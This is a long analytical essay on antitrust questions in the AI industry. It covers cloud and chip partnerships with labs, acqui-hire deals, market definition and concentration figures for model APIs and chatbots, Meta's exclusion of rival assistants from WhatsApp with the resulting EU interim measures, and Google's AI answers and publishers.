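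Long commitments can also shut out competing suppliers. In the Microsoft case, the D.C. Circuit said that exclusive contracts usually have to cover about 40–50% of a market to violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements. An $895 billion commitment would be worrying if it all went to one company, but Anthropic buys from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and its use of several kinds of chip gives it some bargaining power.

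The investments can look circular. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, which runs on Nvidia's chips. Microsoft made an ordinary investment and sale if it paid a fair price for its shares. But if it overpaid by $1 billion, for example, it gave Anthropic a discount of about 3% on the computing, in a form that a cloud company without billions to invest could not match. So regulators would need to know what the shares were worth, which is hard to establish for a fast-growing private company.

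Exclusivity has weakened most. Azure was once OpenAI's only cloud provider. In January 2025 Microsoft accepted a right to match rival offers for new capacity instead. It gave up that right in October, when OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In April 2026 the companies also ended Microsoft's exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud. OpenAI needed more computing than one supplier could provide, and no regulator ordered the changes. In ad tech, publishers could not negotiate an end to the tie between AdX and DFP.

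### Would a cloud owner hold back a rival lab?

Amazon supplies Anthropic with chips and data centres, resells Claude to its cloud customers and also sells them its own Nova models. Google does the same, with Gemini as its own model. This conflict of interest resembles the one in the European Commission's theory about Google's ad exchange, but its strength depends on what customers do next.

Suppose a business spends $100 on Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon takes a $20 commission, and Anthropic spends $50 on Amazon's computing, which costs Amazon $35 to provide. Amazon makes $35, from the $20 commission and a $15 profit on computing. If the business used Amazon's own model, Nova, instead, Amazon would collect the whole $100, spend the same $35 on computing and make $65 before the cost of developing the model. Amazon would therefore gain $30 by getting the customer to switch, perhaps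 by making Claude a little slower.

But some customers would leave for another cloud that offers a faster Claude, and Amazon would lose $35 on each of them. Holding Claude back would be profitable only if more than about 54% of the affected customers (35 ÷ 65) stayed and accepted Nova. Amazon's shares in Anthropic raise that threshold. If Amazon owned 15% of Anthropic, and Anthropic kept the remaining $30 of the sale as profit, Amazon's share of that profit would be $4.50, and the threshold would rise to 61%. Investing in a rival lab can therefore make a cloud owner less likely to harm that lab, but it also gives the owner less reason to compete hard with its own models.

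In ad tech, a publisher that disliked AdX's terms could not get AdWords' advertising money elsewhere, so almost all publishers stayed. Claude, by contrast, is available on all three large clouds. But the CMA found that few customers switch clouds each year, which suggests that many businesses would stay even if their cloud quietly favoured its own model. This conflict of interest is therefore more dangerous for a business with all its data in one cloud than for Anthropic's direct customers. It is also more dangerous for a small lab whose model few customers would miss.

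There is little public evidence that cloud owners discriminate against labs. OpenAI complained that Microsoft was not supplying computing fast enough, and in June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour. The two companies were renegotiating their contract at the time, so OpenAI had a reason to make threats. There is no public evidence that Amazon or Google has slowed Anthropic's work or charged it more than other customers, and Anthropic has grown quickly on their clouds. But the Microsoft licensing finding shows that a cloud owner will use a product it controls against rivals when customers can't easily leave.

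Information may be a greater concern, because a cloud company could gain an advantage like Last Look. The company can see how much computing a lab uses and when that use rises, and a partner may learn about new models before their release. FTC staff worried about this kind of access. A contract can forbid the company's model team from using the information, but the lab would have difficulty proving a breach.

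The main efficiency defence is that cloud owners are also Nvidia's strongest competitors. Google could afford to develop TPUs because its own products needed so many of them, and Anthropic has worked with Amazon's engineers on Trainium. Anthropic's orders gave both chips a large outside customer. A rule that made cloud companies give up chip design, or their stakes in labs, might remove a conflict of interest but also strengthen Nvidia. However, a lab that uses cloud companies' chips to depend less on Nvidia may come to depend on a company whose models compete with its own.

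In the Google Search case, the Justice Department first wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including about 14% of Anthropic. Anthropic told the court that losing Google's money would hurt competition, and the department dropped the request in March 2025, citing the risk of unintended consequences.

### Are the partnerships mergers?

The UK can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another, a lower standard than control. Even so, the CMA found that it could not review the main partnerships as mergers. In September 2024 it ruled out a review of Amazon's investment in Anthropic because Anthropic's UK business was too small to meet the tests. In November 2024 it found that Google's investment had not given it material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not moved from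 influence to control, partly because OpenAI had come to depend less on Microsoft for computing. Because the CMA lacked jurisdiction in each case, it did not decide whether the partnerships harm competition.

In other deals, the larger company takes most of what made the smaller one valuable without buying the company itself. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models. The CMA decided that the deal was a merger because a team and its know-how could amount to a business, but cleared it because Inflection's chatbot had few users. Google later made similar deals with Character.AI and the coding start-up Windsurf, reportedly worth $2.7 billion and $2.4 billion.

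The largest was Nvidia's agreement with Groq on 24 December 2025. Groq designs chips for inference, which means running a trained model. Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology and to hire many of Groq's key employees, including Ross. Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote that the deal "appears to be structured to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators".

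The word *non-exclusive* matters because US law requires companies to report large purchases of shares or assets before they close. An exclusive licence can count as an asset purchase, while a non-exclusive one generally does not. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid reporting the deal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). Nvidia can truthfully reply that Groq still exists and may license its technology to others, but this is weak evidence that Groq can still compete after losing its founder. The department could seek fines but is unlikely to undo the deal.

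The ad tech case suggests that delay would make such a deal harder to challenge. Regulators let Google buy DoubleClick and Admeld, and years later the government could not win on either purchase. If the companies never report a deal, the authorities may not look at it until the employees have moved and the smaller company's customers have left. Buying an AI company's staff can be legitimate, since founders can sell a failing start-up and engineers are free to change jobs. That defence is more convincing for Inflection, which had struggled to attract users, than for a chip designer worth $20 billion to the market leader.

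Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion in an ordinary acquisition. Developers use the site to share data, software and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals, Stan reported.

Of Nvidia's deals, this one looks most like DFP, because a dominant supplier would own software that its competitors also rely on. Hugging Face's tools help models run on several makers' chips. Nvidia could keep the site open, as it has promised, and still let support for AMD's chips fall behind. But the main tools are open source, so competitors could copy them and maintain their own version, which publishers could not do with DFP. Moving the files hosted on Hugging Face and getting developers to look for them elsewhere would be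 harder. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, which gives the department time to challenge it before the companies combine.

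## Is there a monopoly in frontier models?

Nvidia and the big cloud companies have power over the labs they supply, but a lab could also gain a monopoly. No court has ruled on whether one has, but Judge Brinkema's ad tech opinion offers a method for deciding. She defined each market, measured Google's share of it, asked how easily rivals could erode that share, and looked at what Google charged. With frontier models, the result depends largely on how the market is defined, because a different company leads in each possible market.

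### Where the market ends

Courts usually define a market with the hypothetical-monopolist test. They imagine that one company sells every product in a group. If that company would profit from a small, lasting price rise above the competitive level, usually about 5%, the group is a market. If so many customers would leave that the rise would be unprofitable, the court adds the products they would switch to. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gives the example of pencils in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). If a 5% rise in the price of all pencils would make too many people switch to pens, pencils and pens are in the same market.

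Suppose one company sold every closed model, meaning every model that customers can use only through its developer or a partner. If it charges $10 for a certain amount of use and spends $4 providing it, it earns $6 per sale, or $600 on 100 sales. After a 5% price rise it earns $6.50 per sale and needs only about 92 sales to make $600. The price rise is therefore profitable if the company loses fewer than about 8% of its sales. If it would lose more than that to open-weight models, those models belong in the market too. Training costs don't affect this calculation because the company has already spent that money.

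No regulator has published a test like this for AI models. The nearest evidence is OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), which covers a service that connects developers to models from dozens of labs. Open-weight models handled 31% of its tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 73% in the week of 9 November 2026. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending, so on average customers paid roughly eight times as much per token for them. Customers who accept that difference are unlikely to switch because of a further 5% price increase. This suggests a separate market for closed models, at least for difficult tasks where the extra quality is worth the price.

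The growth of open-weight models is evidence against a monopoly, since many developers clearly found them good enough for some work. But evidence of switching can mislead, a problem lawyers call the Cellophane fallacy after a 1956 case about the packaging material. A monopolist raises its price until customers are close to leaving, and at that price even a poor substitute looks attractive. If closed labs already charge too much, the switch to open-weight models exaggerates how closely the two would compete at a fair price. OpenRouter's customers also chose a service built for comparing models, so they probably switch more readily than most businesses.

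Many people pay nothing for an assistant, so a 5% price rise means little to them. In the Meta case, Judge James Boasberg instead asked whether a company that controlled all the apps in question would gain by making them about 5% worse, for example by adding advertisements. He had no direct measurement of this, so he relied partly on what people did when an app became unavailable. When TikTok briefly went offline in the United States, Americans spent 58–72% more time on Instagram. A regulator could study a long ChatGPT outage in the same way, counting how many questions went to Gemini, how many went to Google Search and how many people waited.

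It is also unclear whether search engines belong in the same market as assistants. Judge Mehta found in 2025 that chatbots were not close to replacing search. EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* puts the overlap between ChatGPT's users and Google's at 95%, but people can use both products without treating them as substitutes. The boundary has also become harder to measure. Southern's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (2026) says that an updated report on AI use dropped its comparison with search engines because the comparison could no longer be made reliably.

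### Shares in late 2026

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage market shares. It ranges from almost zero, when there are many tiny companies, to 10,000 for a complete monopoly.

The venture capital firm behind Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimated what businesses spend on models through an API, the connection that lets a company's software send requests to a model. Anthropic had 55% of this spending, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, so the index is:

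55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

The remaining 5% of the market adds at most 25 points. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, here about two and a half. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. But Google's 91% share of publisher ad servers would score 8,281 by itself.

| Market | What the figures count | Largest share | HHI |
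|---|---|---|---|
| Developer access to models | Business spending on APIs, 2026 | Anthropic, 55% | About 4,070 |
| Coding tools | Business spending, 2026 | One company, over 50% | At least 2,900 |
| Consumer assistants | Website visits, mid-2026 | ChatGPT, 54% | About 3,690 |
| Consumer assistants | Website and app sessions, September 2026 | ChatGPT, over 81% | At least 6,560 |
| All models, including open-weight | Tokens on OpenRouter, November 2026 | No closed-model lab above 27% | Unknown |

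These figures are all estimates, and Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has a reason to present Anthropic as the leader. Even if Menlo's figures are right, they do not settle whether there is a monopoly in the legal sense. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an economics paper on chokepoints in the supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that a market can become concentrated because efficient companies win customers.

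Two companies hold 70% of the $34 billion that businesses spent on coding tools, and one of the two holds most of the market, according to *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026). Menlo Ventures estimated that coding agents made by the labs themselves grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. Independent tools nearly tripled to $10 billion. Many of their makers buy models from the labs they compete with, so a lab can still earn money when a customer chooses a rival's tool.

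The consumer figures depend heavily on what is counted. *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* (The Decoder) counts visits to websites. *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a count that also includes phone apps, which probably explains much of the gap. The two leaders are almost level by number of users. ChatGPT has more than a billion a month, according to *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026), and Google has announced a billion for the Gemini app.

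Judge Boasberg faced a similar choice of measures in the Meta case and preferred the time people spent on each app. Most people use several free apps, so counting users makes the apps' shares look more equal. Session counts are closer to time spent than user counts are, although a session can last ten seconds or an hour. *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA* (Loupia, 2026) also reported that ChatGPT sent 95% of the visitors who reached websites from AI assistants in August 2026. Sessions and referrals both suggest that ChatGPT's users rely on it much more than equal user numbers imply.

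Market shares based on reported revenue depend on how labs account for sales through cloud companies. If a customer spends $100 on a model through a cloud company that keeps $20, the lab can report $100 in revenue (gross) or $80 (net), and labs have not all made the same choice. If two labs each sold $100 this way and only one reported the full amount, that lab would appear to have 56% of the market instead of 50%. Counting what customers spend, as Menlo does, avoids this problem but can count the same money twice. If a coding company charges $100 for its tool and pays a lab $60 for the model, the two payments add up to $160, though the final customer paid only $100. The API and coding markets therefore shouldn't simply be added together.

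The usual threshold for monopoly power is a market share of about 70%, but Judge Boasberg also quoted an earlier ruling that the Supreme Court had never found monopoly power at a share below 75%. Only ChatGPT's share of sessions clearly passes both thresholds. That share would be much weaker evidence of monopoly power if a court put search engines in the same market, or if rivals were able to win ChatGPT's users.

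### The warning from *FTC v. Meta*

Rivals have recently won users from the leading chatbot. ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot websites fell from 77.6% to 53.7% in a year, while Gemini's rose from 7.3% to 26.7% and Claude's from 1.4% to nearly 8%. The HHI fell from about 6,100 to 3,700. Business spending on APIs became more concentrated, with the HHI rising from roughly 2,800 to 4,070 as Anthropic's share grew from 40% to 55% and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. But the leader in that market has changed since 2023, when OpenAI had about half of it. Google's ad server, by contrast, kept a share above 90% for years.

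The Meta case shows how such changes can affect a lawsuit. The FTC sued in December 2020, arguing that Meta had protected a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC defined the market as "personal social networking", consisting of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. TikTok, which arrived in the United States in 2018, had more than 170 million monthly American users by the time of the trial in 2025, and Meta had rebuilt its own apps around short videos. Posts from friends accounted for only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram.

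Judge Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. He included TikTok and YouTube in the market, which left Meta with about 30% of the time people spent there. Even without YouTube, the FTC's expert put Meta's share at 54%, and it was falling. The judge accepted that the FTC's narrower market may have existed when the agency sued, or when it let Meta buy Instagram and WhatsApp. But the FTC can seek an injunction only against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so it had to prove that Meta was a monopoly at the time of the trial. His 2021 and 2022 rulings on whether the case could proceed had not mentioned TikTok.

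The FTC is appealing and was still asking the appeals court to revive the case in October 2026, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce has urged the judges not to revive it, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*.

A case filed today against the leader in API sales would reach judgment around the end of 2031 if it took as long as the Meta case. The requirement to prove a present monopoly comes from the FTC's statute, so it may not bind the Justice Department in the same way. In a 2024 trial, Judge Brinkema relied on AdX's shares from 2018 to 2022. But the Justice Department would still have to persuade a judge to order a remedy, and the rise of AI made both Judge Brinkema and Judge Mehta more cautious about ordering one.

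Merger review is faster and does not require proof of a monopoly. If OpenAI bought Google's API business, it would have a 40% share, and the index would rise by 2 × 31 × 9, or 558 points. The merger guidelines presume harm from a rise of more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market. Agencies can therefore block a purchase while the market is still changing, although the partnerships and staff hires described in the previous section often escape review.

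### Power over price

Judge Boasberg distinguished monopoly power from market power, which is the ability to charge more than the cost of one additional sale. Almost every business has some market power. Anthropic clearly has some, because it earned more than any rival in July 2026 despite charging more per token, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*. It has also been strict about discounts for business customers who use up the tokens they bought in advance.

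AdX also refused discounts to almost all its publishers, but customers may respond differently in frontier AI. Index Exchange gained almost nothing by cutting its ad-tech fee. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic's approach gave OpenAI an opening to offer more flexible terms. If those terms win customers from Anthropic, competition is limiting Anthropic's prices. If large discounts from OpenAI and Google repeatedly failed to win business for models of similar quality, that would be much stronger evidence of monopoly power than the 55% share.

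Profits will not settle whether there is a monopoly in frontier models. Judge Boasberg refused to infer a monopoly from Meta's high returns because good management, strong demand or a risky investment could also explain them. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 does not rule out a monopoly either, because a company with a strong position may accept losses now in the hope of charging more later.

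*The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites estimates that the price of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 10 to 13 a year. On OpenRouter, the average price per token fell 84% between early January and late November 2026, while paid use grew 52-fold and spending 8.4-fold. Part of that fall comes from a change in what customers buy. AI agents repeatedly send the same instructions and files to a model, and providers charge about an eighth of the normal input price for repeated text they have stored. Customers also moved to cheaper open-weight models. The average can therefore fall sharply while the best closed model stays expensive.

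Falling prices are still good evidence against a monopoly over yesterday's models. They are weaker evidence against one over the newest models, because the cost of running a model has fallen too. A price can become too high without rising, as with AdX's unchanged fee. A regulator could tell whether customers are getting most of the savings only with the labs' own figures for the cost of serving each model.

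### Will training costs leave room for only a few labs?

The main economic argument for future concentration is that a lab pays for training once, however many customers it has. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. They expected much stronger competition among models behind the frontier. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), Korinek and Vipra described fierce competition among the leaders but still saw economies of scale and scope pushing towards concentration. Economies of scope arise because one general model can serve programmers, lawyers and schools.

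A simple calculation shows how many labs a market can support. If customers spend R dollars a year, labs keep a fraction m after paying to run the models, and each lab spends F on training, then the largest number of equal-sized labs that can break even is:

n = m × R ÷ F

Suppose customers spend $100 billion, labs keep 60% of it, and training costs each lab $10 billion a year. Six labs can survive. If training costs triple while spending doubles, there is room for only four. If training costs triple while spending grows fivefold, there is room for ten.

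Spending has been growing at about that rate. Menlo Ventures estimated that businesses spent $177 billion on using AI in the year to September 2026, 5.4 times as much as the year before. But every dollar spent on developing models brought in only $1.70. The labs received 69% of that, about $1.17, and still had to pay for running the models. They also earn money from consumer subscriptions, but on these figures business customers alone probably don't cover their costs, so the number of frontier labs depends partly on how long investors will pay the difference.

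A larger market may not make room for more labs either. John Sutton showed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that when companies compete by spending on quality, a growing market can lead each of them to spend more instead of attracting new ones. AI labs fit this pattern fairly well, since each has responded to rising revenue by buying more computing power. A newcomer would find it difficult to match Anthropic's roughly $895 billion in spending commitments, though these would become a heavy burden if Anthropic's customers left.

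Sutton's argument is strongest if customers want only the best model. But *Demand for LLMs* (2025), by the economist Andrey Fradkin, uses OpenRouter data to show that apps commonly use several models at the same time. Some new releases took customers from rivals, while others mainly attracted new use. Fradkin concluded that the models differ enough for their developers to keep some pricing power. A lab that is second overall can therefore survive by being better or cheaper at particular tasks. A rival ad server could not survive this way, because a newspaper had to give up Google's to use it.

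Agents may weaken this habit of using several models. In an August 2026 survey of 162 businesses, 33% named OpenAI's platform as their main one for running agents, 24% named Google's and 11% named Anthropic's (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Anthropic leads in API spending but was far behind here, partly because the survey counted companies instead of dollars. Among businesses that used OpenAI's platform, 69% made it their main one, compared with 38% for Anthropic's. Once a company has connected an agent platform to its files, permissions and daily procedures, replacing it could be as slow as replacing an ad server. The survey doesn't show that this has happened, but the possibility makes a lasting monopoly more likely in agent platforms than in the models themselves.

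Labs also use their own models to speed up their research. Suppose the leader's model doubles the productivity of its research staff, while a rival's weaker model raises productivity by 50%. In a year, the leader does two years' worth of research and the rival does 18 months' worth, so the lead grows by six months. If the models speed up research by 20% and 15%, the lead grows by less than three weeks. Even the larger effect may not create a monopoly if computing power becomes the bottleneck, or if the rival can buy the leader's model and use it for its own research. The leader could prevent such purchases by keeping its best model for internal use, but market shares would not reflect that model.

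Nicolas argues that individual models become cheap commodities, but that a lab can still profit by staying ahead of its rivals. How much it can charge depends on how long its lead lasts. The best open-weight models are only a few months behind, and their developers can train on the leading models' answers. Customers who can wait therefore have a much cheaper option. A bank defending itself against a new kind of cyberattack may not be able to wait, and would probably pay a lot to have the best model now.

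### A few labs instead of one

Menlo estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together receive 95% of API spending. Even if none of them is a monopolist, they could harm customers by not competing on price. In US law, Section 2 of the Sherman Act mainly concerns a single company's power, and Section 1 requires an agreement. Companies that keep prices high just by watching each other therefore generally do not violate either section.

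EU law goes further, because Article 102 covers abuse by "one or more" companies, which allows for collective dominance. In the 2002 *Airtours* case, the EU's General Court set out what makes silent coordination plausible. Companies must be able to see what the others are doing and punish anyone who cheats, and customers or outside competitors must be unable to upset the arrangement. *Airtours* was a merger case, but the EU courts later used similar reasoning for collective dominance under Article 102.

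Suppose two labs each earn $50 million a month by keeping prices high. One secretly offers discounts and earns $90 million a month until the other notices and starts a price war, after which each earns $20 million a month. New models reset the competition after six months. If the rival notices after one month, the discounting lab gains an extra $40 million but loses $30 million a month for the next five months, so it would have done better to keep its prices high. If the rival takes three months to notice, the discounting lab gains an extra $120 million and loses $90 million, so discounting pays. Secret discounts and frequent releases therefore both make coordination harder.

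Some features of the AI market would help labs coordinate, and others would make it harder. Labs publish their list prices, which would help, but they negotiate discounts with large customers in private, and a new release can change which model offers the best value. Open-weight developers are also outside competitors of the kind *Airtours* described, who could undermine coordination. Labs currently appear to be competing, since OpenAI is using looser terms to win business from Anthropic. But coordination would become easier if releases slowed, or if governments or safety concerns kept open-weight models out of many businesses.

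Shared investors and suppliers are a less visible route to weaker competition. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) classifies relationships between AI companies by layer, such as capital, infrastructure and models, and allows a single relationship to belong to two. Google's relationship with Anthropic belongs to more than one layer because Google is its investor, supplier and rival. Those ties could soften competition between the two without any agreement on prices. Regulators would miss this if they looked only for a single dominant lab, and they might find no illegal agreement to prosecute.

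## Access to users and content: WhatsApp and Google's AI answers

A lab whose models are as good as its rivals' can still struggle if people never come across its assistant. Most Europeans use WhatsApp and Google Search, and the owners of both now make their own assistants. Meta has tried to keep other companies' chatbots off WhatsApp. Google generates AI answers from the work of publishers that rely on it for readers. Both disputes resemble ad tech because, in each, a company competes with businesses that can't easily do without it.

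### How Meta closed WhatsApp

Companies use WhatsApp's business API to confirm orders and answer customers. Chatbot makers also used it, so someone could add ChatGPT as a contact and send it questions without installing another app. The Spanish company Factoria Elcano launched its assistant, Luzia, on WhatsApp and Telegram in April 2023 and had no app of its own until January 2024.

The Italian Competition Authority (2025) found that Meta had encouraged chatbots on WhatsApp since 2022. Meta also earned money from them, and Elcano's payments grew from about $5,000 to more than $1 million a month in little over a year. In November 2024 Meta stopped charging businesses for replies to customers, including replies written by AI.

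In March 2025 Meta added its assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in Europe and gave it a place in the search bar that no rival could have. On 15 October it changed its business terms to exclude companies whose main service on WhatsApp was an AI assistant, "as determined by Meta in its sole discretion". Other businesses could still use chatbots, for example to take restaurant orders. The new terms applied to new assistants immediately, and existing ones had until 15 January 2026 to leave.

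Italy's regulator was already investigating whether Meta had abused its position by building Meta AI into WhatsApp. It added the ban to the case in November and on 24 December ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy (Italian Competition Authority, *A576*, 2025). The European Commission opened its own case in December for the rest of the European Economic Area.

### Do chatbots need WhatsApp?

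The theory of harm is that Meta could use its strength in messaging to foreclose competition in AI assistants, where it is one of many competitors, by shutting rivals out of WhatsApp. In ad tech, Google similarly used publishers' need for AdWords bids to keep them on its ad server.

There is good evidence that Meta is strong in messaging. The Italian authority estimated that WhatsApp and Messenger had 60–70% of the EU market, measured by monthly users. In Italy, WhatsApp's monthly users equal at least 80% of the population.

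Whether rival assistants need WhatsApp is less clear. Meta told the authority that ChatGPT and Gemini account for 98% of web traffic to chatbots, and that Italians download ChatGPT's app 981,000 times a month. Gemini comes with Android phones, which about 25 million Italians own. Gemini, Claude and Grok found users without ever being on WhatsApp, and anyone who dislikes Meta AI can install another assistant in a minute.

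Many people who use an assistant on WhatsApp don't move to its separate app. OpenAI told the authority that most people who used ChatGPT on WhatsApp had never used it before, and that very few moved to its app when it urged them to. When Elcano tried to move Luzia's users to its own app in 2024, Luzia's monthly users fell by 50–60%. Elcano expected to keep at most half of its WhatsApp users after the ban. Poke, an assistant from the Californian start-up Interaction, works only inside messaging apps.

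All three companies wanted the regulator to act, so they had a reason to stress how much they needed WhatsApp. Elcano's evidence is the most useful because its failed move happened before Meta announced the ban. In a June 2025 planning document, OpenAI staff described WhatsApp as a place to let people try ChatGPT before "graduating them" to OpenAI's own app, and as a way to counter Meta's distribution advantage. That makes WhatsApp useful to the market leader but hardly necessary.

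The ban would therefore do little damage to ChatGPT but could put small assistants that run inside chat apps out of business. Meta said the ban affected fewer than ten of the roughly 600,000 business accounts using the interface in the EU. Interaction answered that this made the exclusion worse, because the harm fell on small independent companies. The theory holds only if those companies matter to competition among assistants as a whole. They might, if people come to prefer assistants they can text like a friend, but nobody has shown that yet. The evidence in ad tech was much stronger, since publishers could get most AdWords bids only through Google's ad exchange.

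Meta also argued that users can switch assistants with little or no difficulty. But its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told investors in April 2025 that although people could easily move between assistants that knew nothing about them, an assistant's memory of its user would start to set it apart. If he is right, the assistant people try first has an advantage, and on WhatsApp that would usually be Meta AI.

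### Meta's technical defence and its fee

Meta said it had built the interface for businesses to talk to their customers, not for general-purpose chatbots. A spokesperson said chatbots "put a strain on our systems" (Reuters, *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots*, 2025). OpenAI found this implausible because it had a few million weekly users on WhatsApp, which has more than two billion, and answered them using its own computers. OpenAI had also offered to help pay for the extra capacity, and said Meta replied that the issue was strategic priorities.

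Meta's claims that the ban was narrow and that the strain was serious can both be true, because a few accounts can generate a lot of traffic, as Elcano's bills suggest. But a company short of capacity can charge for it or limit each customer's use, and Meta's first response was to exclude rivals entirely.

On 4 March 2026, Meta let other AI assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee. In May it also offered a free month, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. The European Commission concluded that the fee was in practice equivalent to the ban (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, called the fee unsustainable for competitors but gave no figures (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026).

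Whether a chatbot's owner can afford the fee depends on its size. If Meta charged 5 cents a message and a user got ten answers a day, the owner would owe Meta $15 a month for someone who probably pays nothing. Meta AI has no such cost, because any fee Meta charged itself would stay inside the company. But Elcano did pay for access before November 2024, so some fee must be affordable.

On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore the free access it had offered before the ban. Meta called this "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" for WhatsApp's business services. The complaint is partly fair over the long run, since heavy users of a network normally contribute to its costs. But the order only gives chatbot makers back the terms Meta chose in 2024, and free access is much easier to enforce than a fair price.

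### Acting before the verdict

The Commission issued its order as an interim measure, which binds a company while an investigation continues. To impose one, the Commission must show an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It had used this power only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Tech Policy Press describes work by the researcher Carla Farinhas, who links the Commission's reluctance to use this power to a more economic approach to competition law, which discouraged early intervention.

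The Commission also had trouble with interim measures in 2001, when it imposed them on the data company IMS Health. The EU court suspended them within months because it had serious doubts about the legal case and thought the harm could be repaired, according to the law firm Steptoe. The Commission later withdrew the measures.

The ad-tech case shows the risk of waiting for a final decision. The Commission took more than four years to decide that Google had broken the law, and a year later it still had not decided on a remedy. At the same pace, its first ruling on WhatsApp would come in early 2030. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, warned that by the end of an ordinary investigation the market could have "tipped", meaning that one product had drawn so many users that rivals could not recover.

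Regulators also moved at different speeds. Italy acted ten weeks after Meta announced the ban, before existing chatbots had to leave WhatsApp. The Commission took almost eight months. Outside Italy, the ban was in full force for seven weeks before Meta replaced it with the fee.

An interim order can hurt a company that later turns out to be innocent. That risk is smaller here because Meta does not have to build anything, only return to its old terms. But the legal reasoning behind the order could make other platforms hesitate to open up. EU law usually condemns a refusal to share a facility only if rivals cannot compete without it. In February 2025 the EU's highest court held that this strict test does not apply where a dominant company built a platform for others to use. The case concerned Google's refusal to let an app for charging electric cars into Android Auto, its software for cars.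 Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* applied the ruling to WhatsApp. On that reasoning, a company that had never admitted chatbots would have been safer than Meta, which admitted them and then changed its mind.

A US court would probably be harder to persuade. Under *Trinko*, Meta could argue that it has no duty to help competitors. Its rivals could cite *Aspen Skiing*, in which a ski company ended a profitable arrangement to hurt a competitor, but Meta had given up much of its income from chatbots a year before it banned them.

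Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, which is advising Meta. The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reported that the Commission had rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical problems justified the ban and that the fee had restored real access. The order lasts until the Commission decides the case, or June 2029 at the latest.

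Meta had five working days to comply. It risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or about €21 million on its 2024 revenue. Steptoe noted after the deadline that nobody had publicly confirmed whether Meta had restored access. Steptoe expects the final ruling to depend on whether WhatsApp is necessary for assistants or merely attractive. If the court applies the Android Auto ruling, the Commission may not have to prove that it is necessary, but it would still have to show that losing access could harm competition.

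### Why publishers say they can't refuse Google

Google uses content from smaller companies in its AI answers, and those companies want the right to withhold it. A Gemini model writes the AI Overviews at the top of Google's results from pages in Google's index, and adds links to some of them. AI Mode, a separate part of Search, answers conversationally.

A newspaper that objects to Google using its articles in AI Overviews has had poor options. Google uses the same crawler, Googlebot, for ordinary results and AI Overviews, so a site that blocks it gradually disappears from search. A separate control, Google-Extended, keeps a site's pages out of the training of Gemini models but does not affect AI Overviews. A "nosnippet" tag stops Google from using a site's text in AI Overviews, but it also removes the preview under the site's ordinary link, so fewer people are likely to click the link.

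The best-known evidence on lost readers comes from the Pew Research Center, which recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an AI summary. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to results pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one.

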